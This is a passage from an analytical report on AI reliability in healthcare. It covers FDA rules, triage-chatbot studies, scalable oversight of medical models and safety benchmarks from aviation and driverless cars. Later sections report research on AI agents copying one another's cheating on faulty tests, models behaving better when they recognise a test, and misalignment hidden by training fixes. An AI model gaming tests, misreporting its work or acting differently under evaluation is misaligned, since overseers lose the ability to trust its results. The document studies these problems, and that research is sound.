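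The time an audit takes to complete is a bigger obstacle than the staff hours it requires. A vendor that updates its software every month will release at least eight newer versions before the auditors finish. Repeating the audit for every release of all 50 models would take about 17 full-time staff.

An algorithm's performance can change even if its software doesn't. The University of Pennsylvania used an algorithm to prompt cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients at high risk of dying. Scientific American reports that the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic and failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors. Penn found the problem through a routine check, but the study's lead author, Ravi Parikh, said many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms.

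Hospitals may also adopt a model without separately deciding to buy it. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models had some from their supplier of electronic health records. Angus and colleagues note that turning on a model that comes with the records system can seem cheap. Such a model may therefore get less scrutiny than a new product, which may help explain how Epic's sepsis model spread widely before independent researchers had tested it.

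Wide adoption also doesn't show that a product works well. Beger, who works for GE HealthCare, cites a survey of 43 large US health systems in which 90% had deployed imaging AI but only 19% reported a high degree of success. Beger blames the way hospitals organise their work more than the algorithms. That may be right, but it is also a convenient explanation for a company that sells imaging equipment and AI. Either way, hospitals bought these products without first making sure they would succeed.

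Some health systems are now making specific people responsible for AI after it is installed. Cleveland Clinic has appointed a chief AI officer, and Corewell Health has a group of doctors, nurses, compliance staff and technical experts who review every pilot before it expands. These arrangements should help, since according to Beger, most health systems have no single team accountable for what happens once a tool is in use.

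### Clinicians who stop using a tool

Clinicians can ignore software that the hospital has already paid for. Beger cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which only 32% of those who adopted an AI scribe used it often enough to benefit much. A vendor risks losing the contract if clinicians don't use its product, so it has a strong reason to find out why they don't.

Doctors are often put off by something other than unreliability, such as the spacing between sentences in Lee's example. A doctor can see at once that a draft is badly formatted or slow to appear, but may never learn that it omitted a symptom. In another study that Beger cites, burnout among 263 physicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in the 30 days after they began using a scribe. Doctors who feel less burned out may keep using a scribe even if it makes more mistakes than they do.

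Clinicians can also adopt tools that their hospital has never checked. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI now offers ChatGPT for Clinicians free to physicians, nurse practitioners and pharmacists. If doctors find it more convenient than the approved product and use it instead, the hospital has less control over quality.

### Software that is not legally a device

A developer can avoid the FDA's review by building a product that the law does not count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created an exemption for some clinical decision support. As the law firm Covington (2026) explains, the software must meet four criteria:

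1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion. A tool that answers a doctor's question and cites the relevant guideline could meet all four, even if its answer is wrong.

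In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the revision with the 2022 version. Many of the changes rely on enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA still considers the software a device but chooses not to regulate it.

| Feature | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
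| A single recommendation | Made the software a device | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Made the software a device | Enforcement discretion in some cases |
| Patient information the software may use | The kind that clinicians and patients normally discuss | Broader, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explanation of the recommendation | Detailed | A summary of the general approach can be enough |
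| Support for urgent decisions | Made the software a device | Still makes the software a device |

For example, software no longer needs FDA review to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It still needs review if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The guidance does not specify how short the time frame must be for review to be required.

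Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington says the FDA kept most of its existing policies and does not consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that software producing risk scores or likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it. For developers of such software, Gonzalez and Newberger's view is more accurate, because a product that needed authorisation in 2025 may not need it now.

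The change was also abrupt. The FDA had defended some of the stricter positions as recently as January 2025, according to Health Law Advisor, and it revised them without asking for public comment. A day later it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

The exemption relies heavily on the fourth criterion, which assumes that a doctor who can check a recommendation will do so. In Qazi's trial, errors planted in a model's advice misled physicians who were free to reject it. The FDA considers automation bias when it applies this criterion, but a developer can meet the criterion by showing the reasons for a recommendation, without having to prove that doctors catch bad recommendations.

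Administrative software gets even less attention. Angus and colleagues note that a program that schedules operating rooms could delay urgent surgery, yet no rule requires anyone to evaluate its effects on patients. Insurers use AI to assess requests for treatment, and many doctors believe this leads to harmful refusals, but Angus and colleagues found no studies of whether it has changed refusal rates. AI scribes are partly administrative too. The FDA has indicated that software that helps with clinical documentation can count as administrative support, although Covington considers it unclear how far this extends.

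### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

People use consumer chatbots without a hospital buying the product or a clinician signing off on its answers. The exemption for decision support does not cover software for patients, so on paper the law is stricter about chatbots that advise patients than about those that advise doctors. But whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", Healthcare Brew (2026) reports. The FDA can look beyond such a disclaimer to how a company designs and markets its product, but it has not regulated ChatGPT Health as a device.

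At first, far fewer people could use ChatGPT Health than ordinary ChatGPT. The first independent study of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared about seven weeks after launch. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with test results or examination findings. They collected 960 responses by running all 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

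For each case, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct answers. The chatbot's recommendation was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that needed only rest at home, although it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

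The widely reported 52% figure comes from only four cases, covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses in a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. In borderline cases, only 3 of its 480 responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered acceptable.

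An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real-world performance. There is some support for this. The study required a single choice from four options and did not allow the chatbot to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six other models. With the original format, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses. When they rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. With the rewritten cases and a forced choice, it was 21%.

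The free-text answers scored as errors usually told the patient to see someone the same day, and often to go to an emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The scorers had to reduce that advice to one of four letters. A physician who checked a sample also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

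The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The study's finding about crisis helpline banners is harder to dismiss. A banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal lab results. The format was the same both times, and normal lab results do not make a suicidal patient safer. Across 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four.

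Later tests of other chatbots have still found missed emergencies, but fewer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and expressed high confidence each time.

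People make these mistakes too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses' and chatbots' triage decisions for children with those of physicians. Nurses agreed with the physicians in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT 4o, an older model, in 76.1%, and Grok 3 in 47.0%. A chatbot could therefore miss some emergencies and still be better than the alternative. But OpenAI did not have to show anyone that ChatGPT Health was better before releasing it, which is a problem for Lee's premise. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the ChatGPT Health study, wants independent evaluation to be routine, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

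Lawsuits may eventually fill part of this gap. Law360 reported in late 2025 that OpenAI faced a wave of suits accusing it of releasing an addictive version of ChatGPT that encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves. The company says it has trained ChatGPT to calm such conversations and direct people to real-world help. A ruling against OpenAI would come only after people had died, but it would give other chatbot makers a strong financial reason to test for these failures.

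### The rules in late 2026

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, announced in FDA (2026), asked for advice on assessing risk, testing devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Its proposals, which are not yet binding, would judge a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A health risk score would rank low on independence, and software that prescribes drugs by itself would rank high. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

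States have acted sooner, mostly on narrower problems. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Texas requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. But Utah has relaxed its rules for companies in its pilots. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so some of these rules may not last.

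The European Union's AI Act goes further, with duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, but companies do not have to meet them yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and the later one applies to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

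European patients still have some protection during the delay, because existing device law already requires an independent body to assess most diagnostic software. A new EU directive also makes clear that software is a product, so people it injures can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

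In the UK, makers can still certify much low-risk medical software themselves. The regulator plans to move more software into stricter classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for healthcare AI. NHS England already treats AI scribes that use generative AI to summarise visits as likely medical devices. A scribe that counts as office software in the US could therefore need registration as a medical device in the UK.

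### Two readings of the evidence

On a favourable reading, the pressures hold developers to a higher standard where a hospital buys the product and a clinician signs the output. Abridge could lose many of its customers after one serious incident. The company runs blind tests of new versions, releases them in stages and publishes some of its results. Few makers of office software do as much, so Lee's account of the company's experience may be accurate.

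On a less favourable reading, much health AI reaches people on the same terms as any other app. Angus and colleagues count more than 350,000 mobile health apps, many of which use AI. Researchers have evaluated only a tiny fraction of such consumer tools, and bad results do not seem to have slowed the market. If the 230 million people who use ChatGPT for health each week ask just one question each, they ask about 12 billion questions a year, some 120 times the number of conversations on Abridge's platform.

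Both readings are partly right, since they describe different products. But even the reading that favours Lee doesn't fully support the premise. If a clinician signs off on the output, a developer can sell software that is less reliable than it would have to be on its own, and US law encourages this by exempting tools whose advice a doctor can check. The eye test's developer had to show in a trial that it worked because no doctor would interpret the images. Where a doctor does check the output, that review often takes the place of a requirement to make the product more reliable.

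### Whether strict standards cost lives

Some people think the standards are already too strict. If a tool would save lives, patients may die while regulators wait for more evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but the harm from delay is real. By OpenAI and Penda Health's own estimate, delaying AI Consult by a year would mean avoidable diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits at Penda's clinics. In the UK, AI can't clear normal films from the backlog of chest X-rays because a person must sign every report.

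Chatbots may help most where care is hard to get. Someone with chest pain at 2 a.m., for example, may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with nobody to ask. Digital Health Insights reports that about 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care.

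The argument depends on the tool being useful, however, which is what the evidence is supposed to establish. Suppose a tool will stay in use for five years. If it works, it prevents 100 serious injuries a year, and if it has a hidden fault, it causes 100 a year. A one-year trial would reveal which, but would delay its release. If the probability that it works is q, the expected number of injuries prevented is:

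- **Release now, with no monitoring:** 5 × 100 × (2q − 1)
- **Trial first, then release only if it works:** 4 × 100 × q

Immediate release is better only if q is above about 83%. A developer that is 70% sure of its product should therefore run the trial, even though the trial will most likely delay a useful product by a year.

The answer changes if monitoring would reveal a fault by the end of the first year, because the hospital could then release the tool immediately and withdraw it if it proved faulty. That would prevent an expected 100 × (2q − 1) injuries in the first year and 4 × 100 × q over the next four, which is more than the trial would prevent whenever q is above 50%.

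The FDA is considering a similar trade. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty about a device's risks and benefits before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could get good tools to patients sooner, but only if the monitoring finds the bad ones. A hospital can compare an AI system's advice with what later happened to the patient, but a chatbot company seldom learns whether someone who followed the advice to wait ended up in an emergency department.

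## Health as a setting for AI alignment research

Lee's argument only works if regulators or customers force developers to make healthcare products more reliable, and for much health AI neither does. Singhal's version avoids this weakness because researchers can choose to work on health without that pressure.

Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that when he began health work at OpenAI about two years earlier, much of the most ambitious safety research used toy settings or mathematics problems. These are easy to study because the right answer is usually known, but a method that works on them may fail on messier tasks. Singhal wanted a setting with well-motivated problems, more concrete feedback and a short-term reason to do the research. In health, people already rely on AI answers, physicians can explain what is wrong with them, and OpenAI's product improves if the research succeeds. But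 a company that chooses research problems this way may neglect safety problems that don't affect its product.

### Getting models to state their uncertainty

Suppose a child with cancer has three to five reasonable options for the next treatment. Singhal said a doctor might present only one to keep things simple, whereas a model could describe them all and point out where the evidence is limited. To do this well, the model has to estimate its uncertainty and express it in words, and Singhal's team has worked on both.

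Singhal said that OpenAI's models now ask more follow-up questions and search for more information when they are unsure. HealthBench includes criteria for whether a reply expresses uncertainty properly. Singhal called the results promising but gave no figures for calibration.

Physicians' ratings suggest that a model's handling of unsettled medical questions is easier to study than its handling of incomplete or ambiguous conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion. The odds that the physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high if the conversation lacked important information or was ambiguously worded, but hardly changed if the medical question itself was unsettled. Physicians apparently find it easier to agree on how a model should discuss an open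 question than on what it should do when the patient hasn't said enough.

### Supervising models that outperform physicians

Scalable oversight research seeks ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains. OpenAI already faces a version of this problem. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built the benchmark, so the gap may overstate its product's advantage. But if models do write better answers than physicians on some tasks, physicians who grade those answers may miss errors or mark down correct but unfamiliar advice.

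Singhal divides scalable oversight into two parts. "Rater scaling" means finding good ways to collect opinions and values from experts or other people, possibly with AI helping them criticise answers. "Value oversight" means using a lot of computing power to train a model to hold those values. For example, OpenAI might ask hundreds of physicians when a chatbot should send someone with chest pain to hospital (rater scaling), then train the model to apply their judgement in conversations no physician has seen (value oversight).

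For the first part, OpenAI works with about 260 physicians. Some compare answers and look for dangerous ones, and a smaller group turns the physicians' collective view into tests and training data. Singhal said that in OpenAI's comparison, the model that applies their criteria agreed with other physicians more closely than the average physician did. However, agreement with physicians is a limited standard, since they often disagree with one another, and Farrow's team found that rubric grading could miss a hundredfold dose error.

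Singhal is hopeful partly because criticising an answer seems easier for models than producing a good one. Abridge's Asawa doubts this holds for clinical answers, and a July 2026 study shows how laborious it can be for a specialist to check them.

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 72 real cases from a Brazilian clinic. An oncologist then checked every claim in ten answers from one of the best systems, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fact-checking agent had already reviewed all ten answers, but the oncologist still found 75 errors. The oncologist's check took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about 95 minutes per answer.

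Many of these errors would be hard to notice in a quick reading. In 17 instances the recommendation was right but the reason given was wrong, and in 12 the answer cited a real source for a claim the source did not support. Another 12 errors were missing recommendations. Only two involved invented references, which are easier to check. Only one oncologist did the review, so nobody knows how many errors remained.

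Almeida and colleagues remark that errors become harder and more expensive to find as models improve and write more elaborate answers. They did not measure this, which would have required timing reviews of weaker models too. Even so, checking every answer this way for all 27 combinations of models and workflows in the study would have taken about 3,100 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one oncologist's working time.

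The researchers showed a model what the patient's own doctors had decided, then had it write the scoring criteria. The systems being tested could not see those decisions. With this extra information, a model can judge answers that it might not have been able to produce. The best system scored 0.594 out of 1. But the method can penalise a system for improving on the doctors' decision, and the researchers have not compared the model's criteria with ones written by physicians.

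Another approach requires less knowledge from each expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers tasks that span several specialties, where no single person knows the right answer but a specialist can still rule out a wrong one. Suppose every question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers incorrectly, there is a one in three chance that the expert ruled out its answer. If experts rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%, and nobody needs to know the correct answers to estimate this. In practice, a cardiologist would probably rule out the most obviously wrong options, which a good model also avoids, so the estimate would understate the model's error rate.

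Researchers can also limit what the AI does so that a physician has a manageable decision to check. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a system interviews the patient but leaves individual medical advice to a physician, who reviews its work afterwards. The system kept to those limits better than human clinicians in the same role. The researchers caution that they designed the workflow around AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well those clinicians normally work.

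### Training on health and testing elsewhere

Singhal thinks the most important long-term question is whether a model's character leads it to do the right thing in situations its developers did not foresee. In June 2026, Singhal's team published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026), which tested whether health is a good place to train for this. The team had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields, each designed to test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. In a health conversation, for instance, a truthful model would correct an unsupported medical claim.

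The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One version of the model spent 5% of this training on health conversations, with rewards for showing the desired traits. A baseline version received only ordinary training, using the same amount of computing power. The health-trained model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. The table gives four results from outside health, and the best possible score on each is 1.

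| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not being deceptive in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The coding result is the most interesting, because a conversation about medication doesn't teach a model to program. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthened general traits, such as honesty, that affect behaviour in many fields. They say in OpenAI's summary of the work that the health result initially surprised them.

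This is good evidence that alignment research in health can be useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show that health is a better setting for it than other fields. The researchers also trained a model on every field except health and science, and it improved on health evaluations. They did not train one only on law or engineering, a comparison that would have shown whether health has a special advantage. Medical content alone was not enough either. When they used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

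Other training material can work too. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a method that trains models on single-turn conversations about alignment dilemmas and makes them safer when they later act as agents. The method rewards a model both for meeting detailed criteria and for following a written statement of how it should behave. Rewarding only adherence to the statement made the model more harmful on one test than it was before training. If that holds in medicine, a developer would need physicians' detailed judgements as well as broad principles.

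The training increased refusals. The model that OpenAI trained on all 12 fields refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals do not explain most of the gain, because the model still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. But in medicine a refusal can itself do harm, as the NOHARM and IatroBench results on omissions showed.

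Another question is whose values the model should learn. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that their traits do not settle this and that society should have a say. Physicians are a sensible source of judgements about drug doses, but patients may want to take more risks than their doctors would. Singhal's interviewer, whose son was being treated for cancer, complained that doctors were too reluctant to act on ideas that made sense but lacked proof. A model trained to agree with doctors could learn the same reluctance, which Singhal said OpenAI wants to avoid.

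### Slow and disputed feedback

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, whereas medical researchers may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. HealthBench provides feedback much faster by relying on physicians' opinions of a reply, but a reply they like may not help the patient. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

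Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the ratings, so OpenAI could not have removed much of this disagreement by replacing a few harsh graders. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it. Adding missing information to the conversations should remove only a small part of the disagreement.

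Singhal replies that disagreement is a reason to consult hundreds of physicians instead of two or three. That gives a better estimate of what physicians think, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Still, a field in which experts disagree may be better preparation for supervising advanced AI than one with agreed answers. If people eventually ask AI systems to plan economic policy or design new institutions, those tasks won't have agreed answers either.

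### Systems that behave differently when tested

Most reliability tests rest on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, so a large enough sample will reveal how often it fails. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that recognise a test and behave better during it. If an AI scribe made serious errors in 1% of real notes but none in notes it recognised as tests, checking 300,000 such test notes would reveal none of those errors.

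A system can also be dependable in pursuit of the wrong goal. Imagine an AI scribe that was rewarded in training for higher bills and therefore exaggerates every diagnosis. If it does this on every run, however the doctor phrases things, and correctly predicts that the doctor will sign, it would score well on consistency, robustness and calibration. Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their measures and warn that an agent with good scores can still pursue goals that conflict with what its user wants.

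*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common training fixes for misbehaviour can leave it in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice presented as teaching material. Using training answers that the model had written itself prevented the hidden misbehaviour, but it did not prevent broad misalignment when the bad advice lacked the educational framing.

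To check whether their model had merely learned to recognise tests, OpenAI's researchers looked separately at 16 evaluations based on data from real use, which should be harder to tell apart from ordinary requests. The model trained on all 12 fields beat the baseline on 14 of these evaluations, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. On the other 37 evaluations, the average gain works out at about 11.5 points. The evaluations measure different things, so the difference doesn't prove that the model behaved better when it noticed a test, but it is a reason to give more weight to the smaller figure.

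Silent trials are useful for this problem because software handling live cases has few clues that nobody will act on its output. Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Singhal said this reasoning has mostly remained understandable English even as OpenAI has done more reinforcement learning, although he expects that to change if the trend continues far enough. Neither method is specific to misalignment in medicine, but hospitals have practical reasons to run silent trials anyway.

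### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Reliability calculations often assume that errors are independent, but that assumption can fail badly when AI agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

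In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see that a system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work remained in the shared record, where other agents could see how to pass the test, and 59 of 172 agents who saw it then cheated.

These figures show how copying can defeat a safeguard. Suppose a hospital has three agents check each prescription and follows the majority, and each agent working alone cheats 7% of the time. If they work independently, at least two will cheat in about 1.4% of cases. If the second and third agents see the first one's accepted work and react as Vaid's agents did, at least two will cheat in about 7% of cases, so the three agents give no more protection than one.

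Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and studied only programming, so the rates may be very different in medicine. They also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, similar cheating is easy to imagine in a clinic. If software accepts a drug renewal only when someone has ticked a box for a recent blood test, an agent might tick it without finding the result, and other agents might learn to do the same.

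The experiments also suggest some precautions. When there was one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with a second warning, 2 did. Starting a new agent for the next task, with only written notes from the previous one, removed most of the carry-over. The simplest precaution for a hospital would be to have agents answer before they can see one another's work, as Amoei's team recommends for clinicians and models.

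### Measuring harm from general faults

Another argument for studying alignment in medicine is that researchers can measure the effects of faults that language models have in every field, such as agreeing with false statements or treating people differently because of irrelevant details. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They repeated each case with the same symptoms but varied details such as the patient's race, housing or sexual orientation. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

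This method partly avoids the problem of disputed answers, because researchers can compare recommendations for two patients who differ only in a trait such as age or sex without first agreeing on which recommendation is right. They still need medical knowledge to interpret a difference, since the trait can be a good reason to recommend a different test. They can often check this against medical guidelines.

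Omar's team measured recommendations in written cases, so their results do not show how many patients such advice has harmed. A hospital could investigate that using its own patients' records. Few researchers who study models on mathematics problems have a comparable way to find out whether a fault hurt someone.

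## What carries over between healthcare and other sectors

Lee's argument assumes that developers work out strong reliability in healthcare first (premise 3) and that the solution will then work elsewhere (premise 4). Premise 3 is true only if healthcare is solving something that aviation, industrial plants and driverless cars have not already solved. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assigning probabilities to aircraft system failures in 1982, decades before AI scribes were sold.

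### Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known target, at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from an overall aim that aircraft systems cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition may occur no more than once in a billion hours.

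Under FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Estimated failure probabilities supplement engineers' judgement rather than replace it. A US rule on propellers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, states that "absolute proof is not possible" at such low probabilities. Aviation still faces the limits of testing that Butler and Finelli described, so manufacturers rely on backup systems and on planned checks for mistakes in the requirements, design and software.

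Backups are harder to arrange for a language model than for a hydraulic pump, because two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, while two pumps rarely break at the same moment. The rule about single failures is easier to adopt, because applying it doesn't require understanding the model. A hospital can assume that its software will one day recommend a fatal dose, then ask what would stop that dose from reaching the patient.

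Relying on doctors to notice an AI's errors is risky. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor reading, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance does so. The equivalent for an AI scribe would be to plant errors in draft notes and count how many of them doctors catch before signing.

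### Safety integrity levels in industrial plants

Industrial engineers grade a protective system, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it may fail when it has to act. The international standard IEC 61508, from the late 1990s, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for systems that rarely have to act. Nuclear plants have their own version of the standard.

| Level | Permitted failures when the system has to act |
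|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A protective system that works 80% of the time does not qualify for any safety integrity level (SIL). Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the acceptable accident rate. If the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the owner will accept a rupture once in 5,000 years, the relief system can fail at most 1 time in 500, which requires SIL 2.

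A hospital could do the same calculation for its doctors' review of AI output. Suppose a prescribing tool suggests a dangerous dose in 1 order in 200, and the hospital will accept 1 in 100,000 reaching a patient. Reviewers may then miss at most 1 dangerous dose in 500, which is again SIL 2. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. That is more than five times the SIL 1 limit of 1 failure in 10. Those radiologists were judging difficult images, and a doctor may find a tenfold overdose easier to spot, but a hospital that relies on review should still find out which level its reviewers reach.

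### Waymo's driving record

Aircraft and shutdown systems mostly run conventional software, so a developer of medical AI could argue that the methods used for them don't suit machine learning. Waymo's driverless cars, which use machine learning, are a closer comparison. Waymo says they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024).

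Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also raises the human injury crash figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than that of human drivers.

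Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data and has described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the main result. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

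Waymo's record includes no appreciable snow, and the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than US drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone.

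*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each new version of its software through simulated scenarios before release and compares the collisions and serious injuries with limits set in advance. One benchmark is a sober driver who is watching the road, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that UN and EU rules for automated driving also take human performance as the baseline, but criticises them for not making clear how developers should handle anything beyond accident statistics.

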